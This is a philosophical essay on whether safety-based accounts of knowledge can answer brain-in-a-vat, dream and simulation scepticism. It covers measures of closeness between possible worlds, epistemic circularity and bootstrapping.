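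Internal methods also have a consequence that Zhao does not discuss. When V is at distance 1, it is closer than B, so it is the closest world in which Suzy has no hands. In V she would still believe she had them. Her belief that she has hands is therefore insensitive as well as unsafe, and she does not know she has hands even while looking at them. Some people will accept this, since so many of her neighbours have the same experience but no hands. Those who find it absurd have some reason to prefer external methods.

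### Lucky evidence or a lucky belief

A defender of external methods can also say that Suzy does have knowledge. Luck does not always prevent knowledge. If you happen to look out of the window as a meteor crosses the sky, you are lucky to have seen it, but you still know that it went past. Philosophers call luck in what evidence you have evidential luck. They contrast it with veritic luck, where you are lucky that your belief is true given the evidence you have. On this view, Suzy is lucky that she still has eyes, but given that she does, it is no accident that she is right.

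Haicheng Zhao first replies that a belief can involve both kinds of luck, so Suzy's luck in having good evidence does not rule out that her belief is also true by luck. This is correct, but it does not show that her belief *is* true by luck.

He also argues that the meteor is a poor comparison. If you had looked out of the window a moment later, you would not have believed that a meteor had gone past. But if the gang had taken Suzy, she would have had the same experience and held the same belief, and that belief would have been false. She is more like a zoo visitor who happens to be looking at the only zebra among cleverly disguised mules. Many philosophers agree that this visitor does not know the animal is a zebra.

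A referee for the paper suggested a better comparison for the other side. A lottery divides students into eight groups, and only Lucy's group has a competent teacher. The other groups are taught many falsehoods, while Lucy gains knowledge, even though she could easily have ended up in another group. Zhao answers that in another group Lucy would have had a different teacher and different experiences, whereas Suzy's experience would have been the same in a vat.

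Zhao's remaining reply uses Pritchard's definition of veritic luck, on which a true belief is lucky if you hold it falsely in many nearby worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. The zoo visitor's belief counts as lucky only if those conditions include how things look to the visitor, and not just which animal is in view. Zhao infers that Suzy's belief is lucky too, because things would look the same to her in a vat.

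This does not quite follow, because the initial conditions might include both how things look and the use of working eyes. The visitor would use the same eyes to look at a mule, but Suzy could not use hers in a vat. Zhao considers a similar objection, that becoming a brain in a vat involves a drastic change to the body. He answers that even if the visitor's body would also change drastically on seeing a mule, the visitor would still not know that the actual animal was a zebra. But the visitor would still need working eyes to see the mule, and the change that matters to Black is losing the use of one's eyes.

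Zhao points out that the gang is just as real as the disguised mules near the visitor, even though nothing around Suzy is a fake. He adds that tracking theorists care about whether a belief could easily have been false, not about what would have made it false. This is a good objection to anyone who adopts a tracking account to rule out luck. Suzy and the zoo visitor could both easily have been wrong without noticing, and external methods hide this in Suzy's case only because her mistake would have begun with an operation.

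### Whether distance still matters

Safety theorists have given different reasons for setting vat worlds aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa sometimes treats these worlds as far away and sometimes writes as if they wouldn't matter even if they were close, because you would be using a different method in them. Pritchard also appeals to both distance and method. The two reasons lead to the same verdict for someone in your position, but to different verdicts for Suzy.

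If vat worlds do not count because the method is different, their distance does not matter. Your belief would be safe whether V was at 9 or at 1. One could say instead that the difference in method makes V remote, but then V would be remote from Suzy too, however many of her classmates the gang had taken. Either way, the reply no longer depends on the claim that being envatted is a far-fetched possibility in a world like ours.

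If methods are individuated internally, the distance to V matters again, but only to whether your belief is safe. Your belief that you are not envatted is insensitive however distant V is, so a defender of sensitivity has to accept Nozick's concession to the sceptic and give up closure. Haicheng Zhao thinks this is still better than Black's position, on which you can know that you are not envatted even when you have only just escaped it. Safety with internal methods is the only combination in the table that treats you differently from Suzy.

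Williamson can avoid the choice because he allows judgements about knowledge to help decide which cases are similar. He can say that Suzy does not know, and that her basis in the vat must therefore be similar enough to count. But he would then be using that judgement to apply the safety test, so the test could not explain the judgement.

Zhao observes that internal methods would add an internalist element to accounts that philosophers usually regard as externalist. The resulting view would still be externalist in an important respect. You and Suzy could have the same experience and reason in the same way, yet you would know that you were not envatted and she would not, because the vat worlds would be closer to her than to you. Neither of you could discover by reflection how close they were. A neo-Moorean who takes this view has to show that vat worlds are remote from you, and so is any other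 situation, such as a dream, in which you might form the same beliefs from the same experience and be wrong.

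## Dreams and simulations: what makes a possibility close

In *Los sueños* (2005), Sosa explained that someone could put your brain in a vat, but not easily, whereas dreaming is part of daily life. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he called the possibility that you are dreaming "too close for comfort". Carter and Cowan (2024) develop this remark into an argument against safety in *Safety and dream scepticism in Sosa's epistemology*.

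We can add to the model a world D, at distance 1, in which you nodded off ten minutes ago and are dreaming that you are still reading this page. If dreamers have beliefs, in D you falsely believe that you are reading, so your actual belief that you are reading is unsafe. Your belief that you have hands is still safe, because you have hands in D too. An ordinary dream therefore threatens your knowledge of your present surroundings, which is much less than a vat threatens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* distinguishes the worry that you are dreaming now from the worry that you have always been dreaming. A lifelong dream could threaten even your knowledge that you have hands, but that possibility seems no closer than having always been a brain in a vat.

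### Whether dreamers believe their dreams

Sosa answers that dreaming is a kind of imagining. He separates what happens *in* a dream from what happens *while* you dream. If a lion chases you in a dream, no lion chases you while you dream, and it can rain while you dream without raining in the dream. So even if you believe in your dream that a lion is chasing you, it does not follow that you really believe it.

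Sosa gives several reasons for thinking that you don't believe what you dream. When you go to bed, you know that you will lie there for hours, and you know roughly where your shoes are. You do not lose these beliefs by falling asleep, so it is hard to see how you could also believe that you are running from a lion. One might reply that you consciously accept that there is a lion while your belief that you are in bed lies dormant, much as people can sincerely deny a prejudice they still hold. But then you would also really make the choices you make in dreams, and Sosa thinks you are not responsible for those at all. He also denies that dreamers have real experiences, because if you really had the experience of a lion running at you and formed no belief about it, you would be grossly irrational every night.

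If Sosa is right, in D you do not believe that you are reading, so D cannot make your belief unsafe, however close it is. Carter and Cowan doubt that safety theorists can rely on this. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming, and some have communicated with researchers by moving their eyes as they slept, so people seem to have some beliefs while they dream. Carter and Cowan also quote a dreamer who noticed that the sun was almost overhead, although it was autumn. The dreamer reasoned, "if my shadow is not equal to my own height, I must be dreaming", then looked down and saw a shadow about 30 centimetres long. Anyone who really reasons this way must have beliefs about the sun and the shadow before realising that they are dreaming. Carter and Cowan accept that this is not decisive, since the dreamer may only have seemed to reason.

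Dreams might threaten knowledge even if dreamers believe nothing. Hamdo (2025), in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, distinguishes what dreaming is like from the threat it poses to knowledge. You might be unable to tell that you are awake, whether or not you would have beliefs if you were asleep. Sosa allows that dreams may threaten knowledge in ways other than making beliefs unsafe. But these other threats would not depend on how easily you could have fallen asleep.

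### How easily you could be dreaming

If dreamers do have beliefs, the distance to D depends on the person and the time of day. Carter and Cowan compare Jay, who is full of caffeine and adrenaline before an inaugural lecture, with John, a single father of two small children who works nine-hour shifts and sleeps very little. A lot would have to be different for Jay to be asleep, but very little for John. Most of us are somewhere in between, though Carter and Cowan think we could often easily be asleep, for example on a long journey or in front of a film.

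For your belief to be unsafe, you must also be able to dream the very thing you now believe. Simpson (2023), in *Why Dreaming Worlds aren't Nearby Possible Worlds*, argues that the dream the sceptic needs is a remote possibility, so if remoteness answers scepticism about vats, it also answers scepticism about dreams. Carter and Cowan think dreams are more ordinary than this suggests. They cite research in which 60 to 75 per cent of dream reports included events from the previous day. Such dreams seem to be especially common soon after people fall asleep. Still, a dream about your desk need not be a dream that you are sitting at it reading this sentence. Some sleepers dream that they have woken up in what seems a perfect copy of their bedroom, but Carter and Cowan note that these false awakenings appear to be infrequent.

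How much this matters depends on how strict the safety condition is. Pritchard allows some mistakes in nearby worlds but none in the very closest. Carter and Cowan do not claim to have shown that dreams fill enough of the nearby worlds to make ordinary beliefs unsafe, but they think it is up to safety theorists to show that no such dream is very close. They also find it odd that Jane's beliefs about what is in front of her should be less secure than James's because she falls asleep more easily, even if she sees just as well.

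It is not always odd, however. In another of their cases, Jeb dreams four or five times a week that he has woken up beside his husband. When he really does wake up and sees his husband, it seems reasonable to doubt that he knows his husband is there. Carter and Cowan accept that safety gives the right result here.

A safety theorist could say that seeing and dreaming are different methods, but this raises a problem much like the one in the case of Suzy, the student whom a gang nearly envatted. Carter and Cowan imagine Carney, who is looking at a real barn but has a brain lesion that would make him hallucinate a barn if he looked at any other barn-like structure. If hallucinating is a different method from seeing, his belief counts as safe, although he seems to be right only by luck.

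Carter and Cowan prefer a weaker safety condition, which Sosa accepts. It covers only worlds in which you have the relevant skill and are in a suitable state and situation to use it. This excludes D, because you are not in a suitable state to use your eyes when you are asleep. Neither is a brain in a vat, so the condition seems to exclude V too, and the reply to the sceptic no longer depends on vats being remote.

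### Simulated minds

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an argument from which it may follow that you are probably living in a computer simulation. It concerns the proportion of minds that are simulated. Suppose that a computer could produce conscious minds, and that some civilisations eventually have enough computing power to simulate whole populations. Let *f* be the share of civilisations that reach this stage, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories that each of those civilisations runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as an ordinary one, then:

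> Share of people who are simulated = *fN* / (*fN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches the stage and each of these runs a thousand histories, *fN* is 10, and ten of every eleven people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the stage, almost none that do run many such simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

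Helton, in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, thinks we cannot dismiss this possibility as we can dismiss the evil demon. We have some reason to expect that advanced AI will be able to run such simulations, and will do so for research or entertainment, whereas the only support for the demon is that we can conceive of it.

The proportion of people in a group is a guide to whether you belong to it only if you have no other evidence about which group you are in. If every simulated person had six fingers and you had five, their number would not matter. But if simulated people have the same sort of evidence as you, it seems that your confidence that you are simulated should roughly match the proportion of people who are.

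### A lottery ticket and a digit of pi

Even if you accept all this and think you are probably simulated, it does not follow that worlds in which you are simulated are close. A lottery ticket, like a ticket in Wallace's raffle, is very unlikely to win, yet it wins in worlds that differ from ours only in how a few numbered balls fell.

Something can also be probable on your evidence without being close. If you have never looked up a particular digit of pi, then as far as you can tell there is a 90 per cent chance that it is not a 7. But if it is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible world, close or remote.

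Suppose that ten people in eleven are simulated, but you are not. It might still be true that you could not easily have been simulated. Most animals on Earth are smaller than a mouse, but that does not mean you could easily have been one of them. If worlds in which you are simulated are remote, your belief that you are not simulated is true and safe, even though the odds on your evidence are ten to one against it. Few people would call that belief knowledge. A neo-Moorean therefore cannot answer Bostrom just by pointing out that worlds in which you are simulated are remote, and has to dispute one of his assumptions or explain why the proportion is not evidence about you.

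Some philosophers define safety by probability instead of closeness. On the simplest version, which Baumann (2015) discusses in *Safety, Virtue, Scepticism*, your belief that p is safe if p is very probable given that you believe it. Bostrom's proportion then matters directly, because if everyone believes that they are not simulated and ten in eleven are wrong, such a belief has only a one in eleven probability of being true. But Baumann points out that a belief in a mathematical truth automatically gets a probability of 1, however foolishly someone came to hold it. This version therefore counts some foolishly formed beliefs as safe, as the simple version based on closeness does.

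### Digital hands

David Chalmers accepts that we cannot know we are not in a simulation, but denies that most of our beliefs would be false if we were. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that the objects in a simulation are real objects made of bits. Helton explains that Chalmers's reason is a view called structuralism. To be a mug, for example, is to play a certain causal role, such as holding liquid for people to drink, so anything in the simulation that plays that role is a mug. Simulated people likewise have digital hands, and are right to believe that they have hands.

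If Chalmers is right, the three-line argument fails when the sceptic replaces the vat with a simulation of this kind. Having hands does not entail that you are not simulated, so you can know that you have hands without knowing that you are not simulated. You can then reject the argument without giving up closure or showing that simulations are remote.

Chalmers admits that structuralism does not secure knowledge of other minds. The people around you, including your friends, might behave exactly as conscious people do and yet have no experiences. Helton adds that being wrong about this would affect many other beliefs, including some about political history and cultural practices. Structuralism also helps less if someone moved you into a simulation last night, since you would then be wrong about where you are and whom you met this morning.

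In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider agrees that simulated objects are real but thinks a simulation could still deceive the people in it. She imagines a designer called Pandora who gives her simulation fictional laws, a fake history and an invented religion, and makes it as different from her own world as she can. Its inhabitants are wrong about a great deal, even if their tables and chairs are real.

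This shows that not every simulation leaves most of your beliefs true, but it is a weaker challenge to beliefs about what is in front of you. Pandora's people could still know that they have hands, and perhaps even know the laws of their own world, although those laws do not hold in Pandora's. They are most clearly wrong about their history.

Schneider also argues that, if Bostrom is right, we cannot dismiss a deceptive simulation as a remote fiction. She allows that the probability that we are in one may be below ten per cent. That may be high enough to worry about, but the lottery example shows that how probable a possibility is does not determine whether it is remote in the sense that matters to safety.

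### Four measures of closeness

Sosa says that a possibility is remote if it could not easily happen, but García objects that it is unclear what he means by this. To say that brain-in-a-vat scenarios are remote, a safety theorist needs some measure of distance between possible worlds. This measure must apply both to a scenario in which you have always been in a vat and to one from the debate about Putnam, in which you were envatted last night, since you lack hands in both.

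The simplest measure of closeness is overall similarity, which compares two worlds in every respect. A world where you were put in a vat last night shares almost all of its history with ours, so it is much closer than one where you have always been in a vat and your whole life outside it never happened. Whether it is close enough to matter depends on how much weight we give to the fact that nobody in our world has the equipment.

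This measure gives the wrong results for some "would" conditionals. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and a wire failed would be far more like ours than a world in ruins. Overall similarity therefore wrongly implies that there would have been no war.

**Miracles and matching history.** In 1979 Lewis answered Fine by ranking the respects in which worlds can differ. He called an event a miracle if it breaks the laws of the actual world. The first priority in his ranking is to avoid big, widespread miracles. The second is to match actual history exactly across as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small miracles. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. A world in which the wire fails needs an extra small miracle and gains only approximate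 similarity to ours.

On Lewis's ranking, a world where you spend your whole life in a vat has to depart from actual history before you were born. A world where scientists envatted you last night can depart later, but unless a big miracle supplies a laboratory, it has to depart early enough for someone to invent the equipment, which might take decades. D can depart from our history ten minutes ago, so it is much closer than either. For Suzy, whose neighbours already have the equipment, a vat world can depart just as recently as D.

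Lewis designed the ranking for "would" conditionals. It determines which of two worlds is closer, but not how far out a safety theorist should look.

**Objective chance.** A third suggestion is that a possibility is close if there is a real chance of it, in the physicist's sense of chance. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, Hawthorne objects that this makes knowledge of the past too easy and knowledge of the future too hard. Once something has happened, there is no longer any chance that it did not. If nobody has envatted you, there is now no chance that someone did so last night or at your birth. But for the same reason, any true belief about the past would be safe, even a lucky guess.

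We could instead ask how likely it was, yesterday evening, that you would be in a vat by morning. The chance was tiny, though perhaps not zero. If any chance above zero makes a possibility close, the vat is close, but so is every freak accident that could happen tomorrow, and you would know almost nothing about the future. If only larger chances make a possibility close, the vat is remote, but your belief that your lottery ticket will lose is also safe.

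**Normality.** On a fourth view, we should consider what happens in normal circumstances. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, distinguishes what could have happened given your specific circumstances from what happens in normal alternatives to them. Being in a vat is abnormal whether it started at birth or last night, so both possibilities are remote. But it is hard to say what counts as normal. If it means what is usual for human beings, even Suzy's vat is abnormal, and her belief is safe. If it means what is usual around her, a vat may be normal for students in her area. If it means what happens to most minds, Bostrom's proportion could make it normal to be simulated.

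Here is how the measures apply to you, assuming that you are awake and nobody in your world has the equipment to envat anyone:

| Measure | Always envatted | Envatted last night | Asleep for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | Remote | Much closer | Close |
| Lewis's ranking | Very remote | Less remote | Close |
| Chance now | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Chance yesterday evening | Zero | Tiny | Depends on your habits |
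| Normality | Abnormal | Abnormal | Depends on the time and your habits |

The first column is somewhat reassuring for safety theorists, because every measure makes a lifelong vat remote. The second is less reassuring, because how remote the recent vat is depends more on the choice of measure. Neither column shows whether the assumption above the table is true.

### Vats inside vats

Ma (2025), in *How Do Skeptics "Know"*, tries to show that vat worlds are close by supposing that they come in levels. You might be a brain in a vat whose world belongs to another brain in a vat, and so on upwards. Ma supposes that worlds at different levels are the same in everything you could observe, including their physical constants, your brain states and your experience. Ma argues that the distance between them is therefore zero on the usual measures. If so, a world in which you are simulated is as close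 as possible, and your belief that you are not simulated is unsafe.

The argument works only if the measure gives no weight to the level you are on, and a safety theorist has no reason to accept such a measure. Overall similarity covers everything in a world, not just what you can observe. A world in which someone is simulating you contains a computer and a further world outside it. If hidden differences like these did not count, the original vat would already be at distance zero, and the extra levels would add nothing. Ma replies that a special rule about levels would conflict with the idea that safety depends only on possible worlds. But safety theorists do not need a special rule, because a computer that exists in only one of two worlds is an ordinary difference between them.

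Ma also describes a sequence of worlds in which "I am not in a simulation" is true at even levels and false at odd ones. But someone at level two is still in a simulation, so the sentence is true only at level zero. Ma accepts that the levels are compatible with a weaker form of safety, which requires a belief to be true in most close worlds rather than all, so the enhanced vat does not refute safety in general. It does show that a measure of closeness based only on what you can observe would be useless against the sceptic.

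### A letter finished after midnight

Baumann argues that safety theorists have a problem whether or not there is a correct measure of closeness. If there is a fact about which worlds are close, Jack's belief that he finished his letter in the twenty-first century is unsafe, because he could easily have finished six minutes sooner, in the twentieth, and believed the same thing. Yet Baumann thinks Jack knows it. If there is no such fact, it is arbitrary to call any world, including a vat world, close or remote.

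Baumann considers the reply that Jack's belief is safe but could easily have been unsafe. The belief is safe if we hold fixed that he finished the letter in 2001, but unsafe if we hold fixed only that he finished it that winter. Baumann sees nothing that makes either description the right one. He also doesn't think it helps to say that six minutes earlier Jack would have formed his belief on a different basis. If the only reason for saying so is that the belief would have been false, the safety condition becomes trivial.

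The part of the dilemma that assumes a real measure of closeness is more convincing. It depends on the judgement that Jack knows which century he is in, which most people would share. The other part is weaker because there can be clear cases without a single correct measure. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it is not arbitrary to call a man with no hair bald. Similarly, the possibility of being a lifelong brain in a vat may be remote on every reasonable measure. The safety theorist then has to say which measures are reasonable, and cannot rule one out just because it makes that possibility close.

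### Choices for a safety theorist

In *The safety conception of knowledge*, Hawthorne and Dietz (2023) identify five important choices a safety theorist must make, and separately discuss the difference between analysing knowledge and modelling it. *A Landscape of Tensions*, in the online magazine 3:16 AM, gives a fuller account of Hawthorne's views. The choices it describes include what closeness is, whether closeness must be symmetric, whether safety is enough for knowledge, and whether safety preserves closure.

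Replacing closeness with the everyday idea of danger does not settle the first of these. In one of Hawthorne's examples, an optimist believes that the lion in front of her will not attack. Unknown to her, it is glued to the ground. She is in no danger of being wrong, yet she does not seem to know that she is safe. Similarity has the opposite problem. Physics suggests that tiny differences between particles can have strange large-scale results, so there may be worlds extremely similar to ours in which the rubbish bag never reaches the basement.

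Hawthorne also doubts that a safety theorist can complete the account by adding another condition. Suppose knowledge is safe, justified belief, and you have a safe but unjustified belief that p and a justified but unsafe belief that q. If you infer "p or q", your conclusion may be both safe and justified, but it still does not look like knowledge.

Hawthorne objects more specifically to Pritchard's requirement that a true belief be due to the believer's ability. Pritchard says that Temp, whose broken thermometer is always right because someone adjusts the room's temperature to match it, does not know that it is three degrees. Suppose Temp works out that the temperature is the cube root of 27 degrees. He has used more of his own ability, but it would be absurd to say that he knows this and not that it is three degrees. Pritchard could answer that skill at arithmetic is the wrong kind of ability,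 since it does not help Temp read the temperature. Hawthorne thinks the problem remains, because people often learn things from others with very little skill of their own, and a condition weak enough to allow this may also be too weak to exclude Temp.

Such cases matter more for an analysis of knowledge than for a model of it. An analysis claims to state exactly what knowledge is, so a single counterexample refutes it. A model can leave things out and still be useful, as a map can. Williamson's safety condition may be more like a model. He uses judgements about knowledge to help decide which cases are close, so he can say that if Jack knows, the earlier finish was not close in the relevant way. But Hawthorne, as reported in 3:16 AM, thinks that in that case the remoteness of vats cannot explain how you know that you are not in one.

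## The embodied thinker and her envatted twin: is the appeal to remoteness circular?

Ann lives in world A of the four-world model. She has hands, and nobody in her world has the equipment to envat anyone. Her twin in world V is a brain that has always been in a vat, and her experience has always matched Ann's exactly. Both read about safety, and each concludes, "Vat worlds are far from mine, so I know I am not in one."

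Ann is right that vat worlds are far from hers, and her twin is wrong. "Mine" refers to a different world for each of them, and we measure distance from the speaker's own world. From A, the nearest vat world is at distance 9. From V it is at distance 0, because V is itself a vat world. (This assumes, as before, that the twin's words mean what Ann's do.)

Everything seems the same to both of them, and they reason in the same way. Critics therefore complain that the appeal to remoteness is circular, because Ann cannot call vat worlds remote without assuming that she is not in one. The complaint could mean several things:

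- Ann's premise already contains her conclusion.
- Her argument could not persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion.
- She relies on perception to show that perception can be trusted.
- The account of knowledge behind her argument is itself circular.

### What Ann's premise contains

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) calls an argument logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. Such an argument is valid, since p follows from p, but it cannot establish anything, because you would have to be entitled to the conclusion before you could use it as a premise.

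Ann's argument is not circular in this sense. Her premise is that no world within distance 3 is a vat world. Her own world is within that distance, so it follows that her world is not a vat world. The premise is stronger than the conclusion, since Suzy is not envatted even though vat worlds are close to her.

The critic is right that Ann's premise could not be true if she were envatted. But in any valid argument with one premise, the premise could not be true if the conclusion were false. Suppose a lifeguard with a drone tells a swimmer that there are no sharks within a mile of the beach, and she infers that there is no shark next to her. The water next to her is part of the area the lifeguard described, but she did not have to check it before believing him.

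To know her premise that V is far from her world, Ann has to compare the two, so she needs to know what her own world is like. Her twin would make the same comparison and get the wrong answer. If Ann first has to establish that she is not in V, she learns nothing new from the argument.

### A condition and a premise

A safety theorist can reply that Ann does not need the premise. On a safety account, her belief that she is not envatted is safe if vat worlds are remote. They have to be remote, but she does not have to know that they are, or even to have thought about it. A four-year-old can know that it is raining without having any views about possible worlds, just as people could see long before anyone knew that seeing requires light to reach the retinas.

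This follows from externalism about knowledge, the view that what turns true belief into knowledge may include facts the believer cannot find out by reflection. If Ann had to know that every such condition was met, each piece of knowledge would require another, and the account would no longer be externalist.

Ann also claims to *know* that she is not envatted, and a safety theorist can treat this claim in the same way. Suppose the distances in the model behave like distances on a map. C is 1 away from A, so it is at least 8 away from V, and B is at least 7 away. Vat worlds are therefore remote from A, B and C. If Ann meets any other conditions for knowledge in all three worlds, she knows in all of them that she is not envatted. Her belief that she knows this is then true in every close world, and so safe. So she may know that she knows, even if she has never investigated how far away vat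 worlds are.

The charge that the premise contains the conclusion therefore applies to Ann, who used remoteness as a premise, and to a philosopher who tells readers that they know they are not envatted because vat worlds are remote. Both need some reason to believe that vat worlds are remote. The charge does not apply to a theorist who treats remoteness only as a condition.

### Explaining and convincing

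Ann's argument would not persuade people who seriously suspected that they were in a vat, because they would also doubt that vat worlds were remote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes two senses of "showing" that something is true. The first requires a good argument with justified premises, and the second requires an argument that your audience accepts as sound. Ann might succeed in the first sense even if she fails in the second.

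Nozick wanted to explain how knowledge is possible, given that we could conceivably be floating in a tank. He was not trying to convince the sceptic. Ranalli (2015), in *Meta-epistemological Scepticism*, credits him, among others, with framing the problem as how knowledge is possible when something seems to make it impossible. Nozick thought that such an explanation could use hypotheses the sceptic would reject.

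Explaining how steel ships float is similar. Someone who knows that a lump of steel sinks may be puzzled that a steel ship floats, and you can remove the puzzle by explaining that a hollow hull displaces enough water to support its weight. This would not convince someone who doubted that there were any ships, but you were asked only how ships float. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne also thinks that epistemology should explain how we can have the knowledge we take ourselves to have, not convince sceptics that we have it.

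How good a reply this is depends on which of Thorpe's two kinds of sceptic you are answering. A sceptic who starts by granting you ordinary knowledge needs you to accept that you do not know you are not envatted. If you can describe a coherent account of knowledge on which you might know it, she has to give you a reason to reject the account. Nozick's explanation does not help against a sceptic who demands proof from the start, but she would question the premises of any other reply too. (Stroud objected that explanations of this sort fail to give us the understanding we want, whether or not they persuade anyone.)

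Ann might also come to doubt her own position. Michael Bergmann discusses a simpler case, in which you have seriously considered whether your colour vision is reliable and decided to suspend judgement. You then lose your justification for believing that the curtains are green, and you cannot get it back by looking at them again. Similarly, if Ann has suspended judgement about whether she is in a vat, it will not help her to rely on beliefs that she would be wrong to hold if she were in one. This limits the appeal to remoteness, since the people who most want an answer to the sceptic may be those who have begun to doubt.

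### Ann's grounds for calling vats remote

Philosophers disagree about how people come to believe that they are not envatted. Haicheng Zhao mentions suggestions that they might rely on perception, on beliefs about what is technically possible, or on an ability to recognise that some possibilities could not easily be actual. Any of these might also seem to support Ann's claim that vat worlds are remote.

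Perception helps her least. She can see her hands and the room, and she may infer that she is not a handless brain. But she does not learn what could easily have happened to her by seeing what is in a room. Suzy, whom the gang could easily have kidnapped, sees much the same things.

Zalabardo suggests a better basis. He thinks most of us know that MI6 keeps no envatted brains because we know that envatting a brain is technically impossible. Roger thinks that people envat brains all the time, so he cannot know it in this way, but Ann can. If nobody has the technology, nobody could easily have envatted her either. Suzy might reason in the same way, but she would be relying on a false belief about what scientists in her world can do.

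But Ann learned what scientists can do from teachers and books, and her twin seems to remember the same lessons. The twin also believes that nobody can keep a brain in a vat, although she is in a vat herself. Her beliefs about surgery and computers describe the world the computer simulates, not the laboratory where she is. If Ann relies on her own beliefs about technology, she assumes that they describe the world she lives in. This assumption seems reasonable when the question is what MI6 does, but it is less clearly reasonable when the question is whether she has always been in a vat.

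Kelp's suggestion avoids the need for such evidence. If someone tells you that a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars, you will probably answer "That's just crazy", even though you can't prove there isn't one. Kelp thinks you are using an ability to recognise that some possibilities could not easily be actual, and that you use the same ability when someone suggests that you are a brain in a vat. You may not be able to say how you do it, just as you may recognise a piece of music as Beethoven's without being able to say how.

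On this view, Ann knows that the vat possibility is remote without working it out from what she sees. Kelp adds that the ability does not let you know that your lottery ticket will lose, since a win could easily happen. This limit is sensible, but it shows how much the view depends on remoteness. The vat hypothesis seems just as crazy to Ann's twin, who is wrong. The feeling that something is crazy has also misled people on other subjects, as when many learned people in the eighteenth century refused to believe that stones fell from the sky. Ann can reply that her reaction comes from a reliable ability, but then she needs some reason to think that it is reliable.

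### Checking perception by looking

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to ask a man whether he is honest, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Reid thought it equally useless to use reason to prove that reason is reliable.

Alston's discussion shows how hard it is to avoid doing this with perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can check by looking, but then you rely on your own eyes. You can set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. Alston even imagines ecology so advanced that ecologists could work out where the goldfinch was without anyone seeing it, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune. They would still depend on observations, both for the laws of their science and for the facts about the garden.

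Less direct arguments have the same problem. We could argue that perception is reliable because it helps us to predict and control events, or because different observers tend to agree, but we rely on perception to check our predictions and to learn what other observers report. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it.

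*Epistemic circularity* is relying on a source of belief to support the claim that the same source is reliable. It differs from logical circularity because the conclusion is not one of the premises. Alston's simplest example is a track-record argument. You list a large number of perceptual beliefs, note that nearly all of them were true, and infer that perception is reliable. The list doesn't include the claim that perception is reliable, but you used perception to decide which beliefs were true.

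Alston argues that you can come to know that perception is reliable through a track-record argument. If perception is reliable, and you can gain knowledge from it without first knowing that it is reliable, then you know the premises and can infer the conclusion from them. By "reliable" he means that perception gives mostly true beliefs in the sort of situation we normally find ourselves in, so mistakes in a world run by a demon do not count. This resembles the safety theorist's treatment of remote worlds. Ann could therefore learn from a track-record argument that her senses are reliable. Her twin could go through the same steps, but the twin's premises and conclusion would be false.

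Richard Fumerton regards this result as a reason to reject externalism. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, calling such attempts pathetic. Pritchard and Ranalli, in *On Metaepistemological Scepticism*, quote his complaint that externalists can ignore sceptical challenges too easily "at all levels". The model illustrates this complaint. If V is remote enough, Ann's belief that she is not envatted is safe, and so is her belief that she knows it. She does not have to do anything to rule out the vat at either level.

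Fumerton thinks Ann lacks direct acquaintance with the facts. When you are in pain, he says, the pain that makes your belief true is before your mind, so you have nothing further to ask. But he does not think anyone is acquainted in this way with facts about physical objects, because you could have the same justification for your beliefs about them while hallucinating. If he is right, no account of knowledge can give Ann this kind of assurance about her hands, so its absence is harder to use as an objection to externalism in particular. His point about track records is more specific, and it is easier to assess with an example that doesn't involve vats.

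### The driver and her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel (2000) describes a driver called Roxanne, who has a very reliable fuel gauge but doesn't know that it is reliable. She simply believes what it shows. One day she decides to find out how good it is, and does the following:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the gauge, that the tank is full.
3. She puts these beliefs together: the gauge reads "full", and the tank is full.
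4. She does the same on many other days, with different readings.
5. She notes that the gauge has been right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

Vogel argues against reliabilism, an externalist view on which a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge, and reasoning from many cases to a general conclusion are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she now knows that her gauge is reliable. But she has learned nothing about the gauge by this procedure, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

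Suppose the gauge has five marks, and a faulty gauge would point to one of them at random each day. If Roxanne checked it against a dipstick for ten days, the chance of a faulty gauge matching every time would be 1 in 5¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.8 million. Ten matches would therefore be excellent evidence that the gauge was not faulty in this way. But Roxanne judges the fuel level by the gauge itself, so she will get ten matches whether or not it works, and they give her no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

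Safety does not obviously solve the problem. If the gauge could not easily have been faulty, Roxanne's belief that it is reliable is true in every close world, and therefore safe. Under a broader safety test, which also covers other conclusions she might have reached by bootstrapping, her belief would fail if she could easily have used the method on a bad gauge. But if every gauge she might have used is equally good, her belief passes the broader test too, although she still has not checked whether the gauge is reliable.

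Sensitivity gives a better result. If the gauge had been unreliable, Roxanne would have followed the same procedure and still believed that it was reliable, so her belief is insensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stewart Cohen observed that our beliefs about our own sources of belief are insensitive too. This is an advantage for Nozick, but his account requires giving up closure and makes much of our knowledge about unobserved things hard to explain.

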